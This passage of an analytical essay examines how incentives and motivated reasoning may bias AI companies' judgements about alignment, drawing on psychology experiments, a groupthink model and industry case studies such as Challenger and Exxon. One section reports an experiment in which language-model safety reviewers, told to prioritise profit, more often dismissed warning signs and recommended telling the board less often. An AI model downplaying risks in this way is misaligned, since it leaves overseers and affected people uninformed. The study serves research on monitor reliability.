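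So far the proposals are vague on this point. Pachocki has set no limit for OpenAI to accept. Anthropic prefers tests of capabilities to perplexity, but Mowshowitz complains that it hasn't named a specific measure. The companies may have an innocent reason for being vague, since US enforcers can treat an invitation to collude as unlawful even if nobody accepts it. But a worried company could take a draft pledge to the Justice Department, where Woodward has already offered a meeting.

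## How do such costs enter the judgement of honest people?

The costs described so far can do harm even if nobody lies about how hard alignment is, because they can affect what people believe. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for the way people weigh evidence, usually without noticing, so that it favours the answer they would like to be true.

### May I believe it, or must I?

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) is still the standard account. In this account, people try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. But their wishes affect which facts they remember, which rules of inference they think of and which studies they criticize. They don't notice this selection, so they feel objective, even though they might have built an equally good case for the opposite view if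 they had wanted to reach it.

In *How We Know What Isn't So* (1991), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich described a double standard in how people judge evidence. When they like a claim, they ask whether they can believe it, and a little respectable evidence is enough, but when they dislike a claim, they ask whether they must believe it, and one flaw in the evidence is enough to reject it. Someone who hopes that alignment is going well may take a good test score at face value but discount a bad one because the model thought its target was simulated. But if the model suspects it is being tested, a good score is doubtful too.

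Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed the double standard in a 1992 study. They gave students a paper strip that supposedly tested saliva for an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Some students believed this meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. Those who believed they had the deficiency waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

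Such findings may have an innocent explanation. It is reasonable to look harder at a surprising result, and people who like a conclusion often already had grounds to believe it. An alignment researcher who has seen methods work for years would question a contrary result even if they owned no shares in an AI company. Kunda accepted that much of the early research could not rule this out, so she tried to do it by having men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous to women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, though they presumably had similar prior beliefs about caffeine, and women showed it only when the article described the health risk as serious. So having something to lose seems to have affected the women's judgement separately from their prior beliefs.

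Evidence can still persuade people of things they don't want to believe. In a 1979 experiment that Kunda discusses, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study suggesting that it deterred crime and another suggesting that it did not. Each side found more faults in the study it disliked. But after reading only one study, and before seeing any criticism of it, people on both sides had moved towards its conclusion. They resisted unwelcome evidence when they had an objection to it. The evidence on alignment is mixed and every test has known weaknesses, so people can nearly always find an objection to a result they dislike.

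### Taking a side

People may also become biased just by working for one side. Lawyers and company staff choose whom to work for, so observing them can't establish that the work caused the bias. Experimenters therefore assign people to sides at random.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, used a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each participant guessed what the judge had awarded, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000. One then played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had half an hour to agree on a settlement while legal fees mounted. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the case, and others only after making their guesses.

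When people knew their roles before reading the evidence, those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,500 more than those playing the driver, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. Only 6% failed among pairs who learned their roles after reading it. It seems to be easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased opinion afterwards. If so, a person who formed a view of alignment before joining an AI company would be less exposed to this bias than one who learned about the problem on the job.

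The result has held up fairly well. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory with largely similar results. Earlier work had found that law students also tend to overrate the side they represent, and Stark and Milyavsky then studied 468 students at twelve US law schools. But Autor's lecture notes on the original experiment, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), list reasons to doubt that the result applies outside the laboratory: the participants were inexperienced, little money was at stake, and they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

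Experienced professionals show the effect as well. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five difficult cases that the accounting rules did not settle. Half read that the company had hired them, and half read that they worked for an outside investor. The auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The auditors also put their own figures on the disputed items, and there the difference between the groups was too small to rule out chance. Still, no real client was involved, and the auditors had good reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and many of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, a firm that had collapsed after a scandal over its audits.

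A second experiment in the same paper tested whether people believed their own biased judgements. Participants played the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them. After advising their clients, the agents privately told the experimenter what they thought the company was worth. They earned extra money if their estimate came close to the value chosen by a panel of neutral experts, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents knew that their roles had influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought that their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

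Some agents received a fixed fee, while others earned more if their client got a good price. The two groups' private estimates did not differ reliably, so taking a side seems to have been enough to bias them. The experiment had only 56 agents, so it could easily have missed a real effect of money. Still, the finding suggests that an alignment researcher who sold every share in the company would not become neutral, because they would still work there with colleagues who hope for a particular answer.

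*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes conflicts of interest as "moral seduction", in which professionals give way a little at a time, often without realising how far they have gone. Laws against fraud deter people who know they are deceiving someone, so these laws do little about a bias that people can't see in themselves.

### Persuading others and choosing not to know

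An AI company's executives spend much of their time persuading investors, customers and recruits that the company will succeed. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022) studied how arguing a case affects the arguer's own beliefs, using two field experiments at international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. Debaters became more confident in the position they had to defend, and their beliefs about relevant facts shifted towards it. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not remove the effect, nor did paying debaters ten times as much for accurate answers. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, so skilled debaters may have some protection against it.

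An earlier laboratory experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele, published in 2019, suggests why people might persuade themselves. People who knew they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well on a test became more confident that they had, and greater confidence made them more convincing. A chief executive who believes the pitch will probably raise more money than one who doesn't, and may defend it for years, where debaters defend a position for minutes. But some AI executives also argue in public that their technology is dangerous. Amodei's essays argue both that the risk is serious and that safe AI is possible. If arguing changes beliefs, writing those essays should strengthen his belief in both claims, though neither is the strong conclusion.

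People can also protect a comfortable belief by avoiding information that might contradict it. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) asked people to choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. About three quarters chose the equal split. In another version, people knew which option gave them $6 and which gave them $5, but a hidden coin toss had decided whether the $6 option was bad or good for the stranger. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44% didn't. When the $6 option was in fact bad for the stranger, only about 38% chose the equal split. Apparently, many people will behave fairly if they know the consequences, but would rather not find out.

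The finding that people avoid unwelcome information is among the better supported ones. A review by Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) of 22 studies with more than 6,500 participants found that about 40% of people, given the option, avoided learning how their choices affected others. But Zachary Grossman showed in 2014 that far fewer people stay ignorant when they have to choose ignorance actively. In an AI company, ignorance is usually the default, because a study that might produce bad news about alignment doesn't get done unless somebody pushes for it.

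The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that people think events are likelier because they want them. *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* describes the earlier evidence for it as "weak and controversial", although there is strong evidence that people bet more heavily on what they want. Some experiments have found that people respond less to bad news than to good news about their own intelligence or looks, but Kai Barron (2021) found no such difference when the news was only about money. Money alone may therefore distort beliefs less than pride does, though staff at AI companies have both at stake.

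### Why denial can spread through a company

Colleagues might correct one person's bias, but they can also make it worse. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) sets out a mathematical model of when they make it worse.

Several people work on a joint project, and all of them receive the same news about it, good or bad. Each decides, perhaps unconsciously, whether to accept bad news or explain it away. Each then decides whether to go on working. Those who accept the bad news stop, and those who explain it away continue. Finally the project pays each person

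U = θ × [α × e + (1 − α) × ē]

Here e is 1 if the person went on and 0 if the person stopped, and ē is the share of the others who went on. The value of the project, θ, is θ_H after good news and θ_L after bad news. Until the result arrives, people also enjoy hope or suffer dread, depending on what they expect.

Denial gives a person hope, but it also keeps them working on something that may do harm. Colleagues' behaviour doesn't change the harm from the person's own work, but it does change how painful the truth is. If the colleagues have all faced the bad news and stopped, the truth is easy to bear because the harmful project is over. If they are all pressing on, anyone who faces the truth has to live with knowing that harm is coming and that they can't prevent it, which makes denial more tempting. Denial therefore spreads only if θ_L is negative, meaning that others' persistence makes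 things worse. When persistence still does some good in bad times, as when bank staff keep making ordinary safe loans in a mild recession, other people's optimism makes the bad news easier to accept.

Bénabou shows that general realism and general denial can both be stable in the same organisation if

(1 − q) × (θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α) × (−θ_L)

where q is the chance of good news. The right side is the harm that everyone else's persistence does to one person, which denial allows that person not to think about. The left side is a loss of hope that habitual deniers suffer, because they know that their good news may be wishful thinking. The inequality means that the first outweighs the second.

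The following table gives a meaning for each quantity at an AI company and a value for a worked example. The values are invented.

| Symbol | In the model | At an AI company | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | Chance of good news | Initial chance that present alignment methods will work | 0.8 |
| θ_H | Value of going on after good news | Safe AI, a successful company, cured diseases | 1 |
| θ_L | Value of going on after bad news | Building systems that nobody can control | −1 |
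| α | Share of the outcome that depends on one's own choice | One person's influence, compared with that of colleagues | 0.4 |
| c | Effort of going on | Work and stress | 0.1 |
| s | Weight of hope and dread | How much the future affects one's mood today | 0.45 |

The left side of the condition is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the right side is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so both patterns are possible. Suppose the news is bad. If denial takes no effort and people don't discount the future, one person's total payoff, including hope and dread, is:

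| | Face the news | Deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else faces it | 0 | −0.05 |
| Everyone else denies it | −0.87 | −0.83 |

In both rows, denial makes a person worse off by 0.5, with 0.1 from effort and 0.4 from the harm of their own contribution. If the others have stopped, denial brings hope worth 0.45, which is less than that loss. If the others go on, denial replaces dread worth -0.27 with hope worth 0.27, and this gain of 0.54 is more than the loss. So each person does best by doing what the rest do. Everyone would be much better off if they all faced the news, but nobody gains by facing it first.

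With these values, both patterns are stable only when s, which measures how much hope and dread matter, is between about 0.42 and 0.5. Below that range everyone faces the news, and above it nobody does.

An ordinary employee has far less than a 0.4 share of influence over the outcome, which makes the condition easier to meet. "Everyone else" can also include rival companies. Competition already makes stopping alone seem pointless, and it can then also keep people from believing they ought to stop. A researcher might accept the strong conclusion if doing so could end the danger, but would only feel dread from accepting it if they expected five other companies to carry on regardless.

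The model also predicts that denial will spread from the top. Employees have more reason to share their leader's denial than the leader has to share theirs, because a chief executive's mistakes can put employees out of work, while one employee's mistake hardly affects the chief executive. On this account, the organisations most at risk of denial have a new and complex technology, a large likely gain, a small chance of disaster and members who can't easily leave. Frontier AI companies fit this description closely, and even an employee who resigned could not escape a worldwide catastrophe. But the fit doesn't show that anyone there is in denial, because a company in the example could settle on realism under the same incentives.

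Bénabou wrote in the paper that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm. The best evidence he cited came from the US housing bubble. Ing-Haw Cheng and colleagues found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers or analysts of other industries to buy a house at the top of the market, and slower to sell when prices fell. People knowingly misleading investors would have avoided buying houses themselves, so these managers seem to have believed in what they were selling.

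The model assumes that people find hope pleasant and suppress bad news to keep it. This is a weakness, because many people who work on AI safety dwell on bad news. Bénabou notes that people who mainly want to avoid disappointment could instead talk themselves out of good news, though he considers this less common.

Optimism can also spread to people who aren't seeking comfort. In the laboratory markets of *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, some people bet heavily on the outcome they wanted. Others took the large bets as a sign of inside knowledge and became more optimistic. Similarly, an engineer at one AI company may see a rival sign computing contracts that run to 2045 and assume that people there have good reasons to think alignment will work.

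### Where alignment judgements are most exposed

People's wishes influence their judgement most where the rules leave a choice open. In alignment work, the first such choice is what to measure. Autor describes a survey of American teachers' unions and school boards, which negotiate pay by comparing their district with similar ones. The unions tended to list better-paid districts than the boards did, and each side's choices could be defended. An AI company chooses among tests of its models in much the same way. It can test for kinds of misbehaviour that it knows how to provoke, and usually knows how to fix, or for kinds that might appear only in much more capable systems. Tests of the first kind give clearer results, which is a respectable scientific reason to prefer them, but they are also more likely to bring good news.

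A team also has to decide how to read an ambiguous result. Suppose a model is bad enough to fail a test half the time. The team accepts a pass at once, but after a failure it checks the test for faults and runs it again, as any careful team might. The model then has a 75% chance of passing, or 87.5% if the team allows a second repeat. The team ran every test honestly, but it biased the result by checking only the failures.

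Somebody must then decide how much evidence should raise an alarm, and a company can get this wrong even if its beliefs are unbiased. If a false alarm causes a loss of F and a missed danger causes a loss of M, it makes sense to raise the alarm when the chance of danger exceeds F ÷ (F + M). If a needless stop would lose 10 units and a missed danger would lose the world 990, the threshold is 1%. But if the company would bear only 90 of the 990, the threshold that serves its own interests is 10%. Its leaders might honestly estimate the danger at 5% and carry on. They might also describe this as a scientific judgement that the evidence is too weak, although the decision depends on ignoring the losses other people would bear.

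Finally, a warning has to reach the people who can act on it. The warning about the agents' message board at OpenAI took weeks to do so. Nothing suggests that motivated reasoning caused that delay, but every manager who receives a warning has to decide whether it is serious enough to pass on, and small biases compound. If each of four managers passes on 90% of serious warnings, about 66% reach the top, compared with only 41% if each passes on 80%.

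### When an AI system reads the warning

AI companies increasingly use their own models for this kind of reading and sorting, as OpenAI does with its monitors. An AI system has no shares or career, but its instructions can bias its judgement.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight language models reviewed documents for an imaginary maker of cleaning products. Each document contained an unclear warning sign and a reassuring comment from an in-house expert. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that this was still below the threshold for a report to the board. Some models were given only a job description. Others were also told that their main objective was to maximise profit, and that they should neither raise the alarm over routine matters nor miss serious risks.

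Across 3,600 trials, the profit instruction raised the share of judgements that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. It also lowered the share of cases in which the models recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. More than 99% of the models' written reasoning acknowledged the warning sign, but the share that used financial arguments to dismiss it rose from 24% to 36%. If three such reviewers, judging independently, each had to forward a warning, about 41% of warnings would get through without the profit instruction and 22% with it.

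The exact parallel that So sees with human motivated reasoning probably goes too far. A model told to put profit first may simply be giving profit more weight, as instructed. In reply, So notes that the models also rated the same risk as less severe, though he concedes that the rating did not separate harm to people from harm to the business. In a follow-up test, an instruction to use "reasonable diligence" moved judgements by 6.1 points, almost as much as some of the business goals did, although this result fell just short of statistical significance. An instruction to pursue safety alone had almost no effect. Perhaps any general instruction to be businesslike makes these models more relaxed about risk, whether or not it mentions profit.

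The effect also varied widely. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini shifted by more than 15 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model barely shifted. In a small preliminary test, o4-mini's shift fell from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned for longer. All these models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which may resist the pressure better. Every model reported the danger when it was obvious, so the pressure worked only on doubtful cases, as it did with Kunda's readers.

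A company might well tell its safety monitors to avoid false alarms, for good practical reasons, though it is unlikely to tell them to maximise profit. The experiment shows that ordinary wording can change what reaches a board. Unlike a person's motives, a model's instructions are written down, so anyone with access can remove a sentence and run the same case again.

### What an argument from motives can show

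None of this shows that the companies are wrong about alignment, since a person can want something to be true and be right about it. Whether alignment methods will work depends on facts about AI systems, so anyone who wants to refute a company's judgement has to argue about those facts.

An assessor's motive can change how much weight its judgement deserves from someone who can't check the facts. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be manageable or hard, and a neutral assessor is right 80% of the time in either case. Suppose also that a company with a lot to lose says "manageable" 95% of the time when alignment is manageable and 50% of the time when it is hard.

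| Statement | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|
| Neutral assessor says "manageable" | 80% |
| Company says "manageable" | 66% |
| Neutral assessor says "hard" | 80% |
| Company says "hard" | 91% |

The company's reassurance is still evidence, though weaker than a neutral assessor's. Its admission that alignment is hard would be stronger evidence than the assessor's, because the company rarely says this when it isn't true. This applies only to the strong conclusion, since the weak one does a company little harm.

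It is much harder to say how much to discount. The 50% in the example is invented, and no experiment can supply the real figure. The auditors' approval rates differed by eight percentage points on cases that took them minutes, whereas people at AI companies have thought about alignment for years, publish much of their evidence and hear constant criticism. Many also know the research on bias well. Experience may help, since the effect on debaters was smaller than in the laboratory, but knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, as the buyers' agents showed. Larger stakes may not help much either. When Benjamin Enke and colleagues (2023) offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers to standard reasoning problems, the students worked longer but did only slightly better. However, those problems tested for ordinary mistakes, not for bias towards a conclusion the students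 wanted to reach.

The companies' critics also have interests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has paid its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year and its president, Nate Soares, about $235,000. If they announced that the danger from AI was small, many donors would probably leave. These sums are far smaller than the average holding of $44 million at Anthropic, and both men could probably earn as much elsewhere, since Soares used to be a software engineer at Google and Microsoft. But the experiments suggest that belonging to a side can bias people even when it doesn't pay, and someone who has warned of disaster for twenty years has a reputation to protect. Critics can also apply the double standard, by taking every escaped agent as proof and dismissing every encouraging result as an artifact of the test.

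A critic who dismisses the companies' view because of their financial incentives should expect others to dismiss the critic's view on the same grounds. The two sides' incentives needn't be equally strong, but comparing them can't settle how hard alignment is. A change of mind that goes against someone's incentives is more telling, and Yudkowsky has changed MIRI's purpose twice. In 2001 he began to shift its aim from building advanced AI quickly to making it safe, and in the early 2020s he decided that alignment research would not succeed in time and that MIRI should concentrate on warning people. Both changes risked losing supporters, but both were towards greater alarm, so they are weak evidence of how he would respond to good news. One donor gave him cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel financially free to change his mind.

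## What have other industries done with evidence against their main project?

The experiments on motivated reasoning mostly lasted minutes or hours and involved little money. Some organisations have faced evidence against a main project for years, with billions of dollars or people's lives at stake. In the five cases below, NASA, Exxon and the credit-rating agencies continued with their projects, while DuPont and the owners of the self-driving company Argo AI abandoned theirs. The five are not a random sample, because the first three are famous for the harm that followed, and few people study a company that ignored a fault when no harm resulted. So the cases can show how an organisation comes to ignore or accept bad news, but not how often either happens.

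### Challenger: how damage became normal

NASA's Space Shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the company Morton Thiokol built in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments against the hot gas inside. On 28 January 1986, after an unusually cold night, a joint leaked. The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

Engineers had doubted the joint for nine years. In a 1977 test it opened slightly under pressure instead of closing, and an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, according to the Rogers Commission's official inquiry, *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one of the rings. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected gas to reach them. But the shuttle returned safely,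 and as more flights came back with damaged rings, the two organisations raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, meaning that people gradually accept warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone badly wrong. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that she expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules, but found people who had followed NASA's procedures. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the warnings didn't alarm them. A flight with damage was often followed by one without, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. A very strange result looked like a fluke, and damage that kept coming back began to seem like normal operation. NASA's managers did accept expensive delays for faults that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as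 a cracked fuel duct, but the evidence about the O-rings was ambiguous enough to let them avoid a delay.

Some of that ambiguity came from poor analysis. The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F, and Thiokol's engineers suspected that cold made the damage worse, but warm flights had come back damaged too. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had properly compared the damaged flights with the undamaged ones. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

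The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. It flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68. Engineers could be optimistic too. NASA's engineers at Marshall put the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 300, while engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000.

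Managers could cite 24 shuttle flights without a loss before Challenger's last launch, but that record did little to show whose estimate of the risk was right. A shuttle with a 1 in 100 chance of failing on each flight has a 79% chance of surviving 24 of them. The damaged rings were much better evidence, but officials took them as reassuring. Gas had eaten through a third of one ring's radius, and a test suggested that a ring would hold until the damage was three times as deep, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion showed that the design had failed.

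The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the coldest temperature of any earlier flight. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and Thiokol's team left the call to confer. A senior manager asked Bob Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his mind. Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show it was ready to fly, but that night he felt he had to prove the motor would fail, and he couldn't. The burden of proof had shifted even though the evidence was the same. A similar shift seems to have happened between Anthropic's 2023 and 2026 statements about when it would hold back.

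The people who approved the launch never heard about this argument. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure can hide a problem's seriousness even if nobody conceals it. Top managers relied on the project teams' analysis, which grew shorter as it moved up. In February 1985, after the coldest flight so far, an 18-page briefing warned that low temperatures made leaks more likely, but the top level of review saw a one-page chart that didn't mention temperature. The safety staff depended on NASA's management for money and authority, and the Rogers Commission noted that nobody thought to invite one of them to the call before the launch.

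Feynman accepted that managers may have believed their figures, but he also suspected them of exaggerating to protect NASA's funding. He compared the flights to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) rejects that comparison because a player knows the danger. The board, which investigated the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, found that NASA had again grown used to a recurring fault, this time foam breaking off the fuel tank. Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so the report's agreement with her is not independent. But she had published her theory seven years before Columbia was lost, and NASA then repeated the pattern.

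Feynman saw no gradual loosening of standards in one part of the shuttle programme, the testing of its flight software. A separate group tested the software as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. Even so, managers had recently suggested cutting some of the tests as unnecessary.

### Exxon: accurate forecasts and public doubt

While NASA never concluded that the joint in Challenger's booster rocket was unsafe, Exxon's scientists did conclude that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. The company's executives told the public that nobody could be sure.

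Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected all the known warming forecasts that ExxonMobil's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five scientific papers, and compared them with the warming that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, 63% to 83% were accurate. The forecasts averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 models by academic and government scientists. ExxonMobil's scientists also expected human-caused warming to be detectable by about 2000, which was roughly right.

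An internal Exxon memo from 1988 recommended that the company emphasise uncertainty in the science. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that forecasts rested on "completely unproven climate models" or speculation, and in 2013 his successor called the models "not competent". The company's own scientists reported about as much uncertainty in their forecasts as outside researchers did, but their range of estimates excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming.

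Two of the study's three authors disclose that they have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns against them. ExxonMobil rejects the accusation that it "knew" and says its understanding developed along with that of other scientists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exxon Mobil publicly denied global warming for years but quietly predicted it* (2023). The company also says its research led to more than 150 papers, 50 of them peer-reviewed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Exxon Mobil dismissed its own researchers' climate predictions*. It won a 2019 trial in New York over whether it had misled investors, as *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* notes, but that case was about how it accounted for the costs of future climate rules.

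Exxon's scientists shared their conclusion with other scientists in those papers, so it wasn't quite a secret, but the company's executives told everyone else something different. The documents don't show what Raymond believed. He may have been lying, or he may have found a flaw in every forecast because he didn't want it to be true. Either way, good research by Exxon's scientists didn't mean that its leaders would accept the results. Customers couldn't tell from the petrol that anything was wrong, and the company had nothing comparable to sell them instead. It had worked on solar panels and lithium batteries in the 1970s but gave up both.

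### Rating agencies: selling the reassurance

Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, investors once paid for these ratings, but in 1970 the agencies began charging the issuer, the company or bank that sells the bond. An issuer that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another.

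This arrangement seems to have affected the ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the ratings that the two agencies gave the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose to match. The increase came in bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where S&P had more to gain from being generous.

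In the 2000s, banks bundled thousands of home loans together, many of them to people with poor credit, and sold investors the right to the repayments in layers. The top layer lost money only after the layers beneath it had lost everything, so it could deserve an AAA rating if the borrowers were unlikely to default at the same time. Rating agencies had to estimate that likelihood, and they relied mostly on data from years when house prices were rising. Each agency rated more than 10,000 of these securities in 2006 and 2007. Then house prices fell and borrowers across the country defaulted together. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that, from July 2007, the agencies cut the vast majority of the AAA ratings to junk.

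Some people inside the agencies had seen the problem. In an email reproduced by Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group, Moody's chief credit officer wrote that the quality of the firm's ratings was at risk from its focus on market share and profit, and from bankers' constant pitches, which could colour analysts' judgement. Froeba (2010), a former Moody's employee, testified that senior managers had imposed a "cultural revolution" on the firm. *Tunnel vision at Moody's and S&P* (Barr, 2010) reports that Gary Witt, a former managing director, described a management fixated on its battle with S&P for market share. Froeba and Witt gave their accounts after the disaster, when their old firm was easy to blame.

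John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang (2012) studied 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are securities built out of other debts. They compared the share of each that a leading rating agency rated AAA with the share that the agency's own main model supported. The agency often rated a larger share AAA than the model supported, and it added the most where the model supported the smallest share. The securities with the largest adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades than the rest, which would be unexpected if the adjustments had corrected the model's mistakes.

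The head of S&P told Congress that "virtually no one" had anticipated the crisis, according to *Rating agencies "sold their souls"*. That defence is partly fair, but other people felt safe partly because they trusted the ratings. Brookings' *Credit rating agencies in the crosshairs* quotes the head of the SEC admitting that regulators had relied on the ratings too. The rules also added to the pressure, because many banks and pension funds had to hold highly rated assets, while the law barred the SEC from overseeing how the agencies' models worked, as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations explains.

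Froeba believed that the older, stricter Moody's might have been able to stop the bubble, according to HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. But S&P would gladly have taken the business. Moody's was in much the same position as an AI company that expects its rivals to carry on if it stops.

### DuPont: a promise kept after fourteen years

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed this, but promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they threatened health. Like Amodei's promise to stop, DuPont's depended on what the company came to believe.

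The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. DuPont looked for substitutes for other uses but cut back the work around 1980, when further rules seemed unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont publicly supported international limits the next year, and in September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs by half before the end of the century.

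Three US senators then asked DuPont to keep its promise. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a large scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, where most of DuPont's customers lived. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

The panel seems to have persuaded DuPont. It was an outside body that measured something both sides had long agreed was important, and a DuPont scientist had served on it. But DuPont's financial risk was also limited. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, roughly 2% of its sales. It had possible substitutes in development, and it kept making CFCs into the 1990s while substitutes came in, so it never had to leave the market with nothing to sell. The treaty would also force its competitors to cut production.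 James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe (1997) argue that DuPont expected to profit from the change because the substitutes would sell for more. That helps explain why it supported limits, but not why it changed its position within three weeks in March, when the likely profits stayed much the same.

### Argo AI: owners who could walk away

Argo AI was developing cars that could drive without human supervision. Ford committed $1 billion to it in 2017, and Volkswagen joined in 2020 with $2.6 billion in cash and assets, in a deal that valued Argo at more than $7 billion. The two owners closed it in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, which left it with a loss of $827 million for the quarter, and Volkswagen wrote off about €1.9 billion.

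Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off, and that Ford wouldn't necessarily have to create the technology itself. Ford also said Argo had been unable to attract new investors, and moved its own spending to driver-assistance systems, which it could sell much sooner.

Argo's owners, Ford and Volkswagen, made this decision, and they had millions of ordinary cars to sell. The managers of the Shoreham nuclear plant had no such business to fall back on. Both carmakers had also changed leaders since the original deals. Farley had run Ford since 2020, and Oliver Blume had been head of Volkswagen for less than two months. This fits the study in which banks recognised bad loans faster after senior managers left, although Farley was already a senior executive at Ford when it first invested.

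Closing Argo is only a loose parallel to the strong conclusion about alignment. Ford thought that driverless cars would take too long to make money, not that building them would be a disaster, so its financial interests eventually favoured stopping. Its pessimism may also have gone too far. Waymo, a sister company of Google, kept going and by 2025 was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week. Farley may still have been right about profits, but people at AI companies can reasonably point to Waymo as a reason to doubt claims that their methods will never work.

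### What carries over to AI companies

| Case | Who saw the evidence | What the organisation did | Could customers see the failure? | Was there a substitute? | Did a regulator force the matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Engineers and project managers, with top managers seeing summaries | Failed to conclude | Not before the accident | A redesigned joint, after a long delay | No |
| Exxon | Its scientists and senior managers | Scientists concluded, but executives publicly cast doubt | No | Not on the scale of oil | No |
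| Rating agencies | Some analysts and managers | Failed to conclude, despite private doubts | Not until borrowers defaulted | Stricter ratings, which issuers could avoid | No, and rules increased demand for AAA |
| DuPont | Outside scientists and its own | Accepted the conclusion after 14 years | No, but scientists could measure ozone | Yes, in development | Partly, since a treaty required a cut of half |
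| Argo AI | Its staff and both owners | The owners accepted the conclusion | Yes, since it had no finished product to sell widely | Yes, driver assistance | No, but new investors stayed away |

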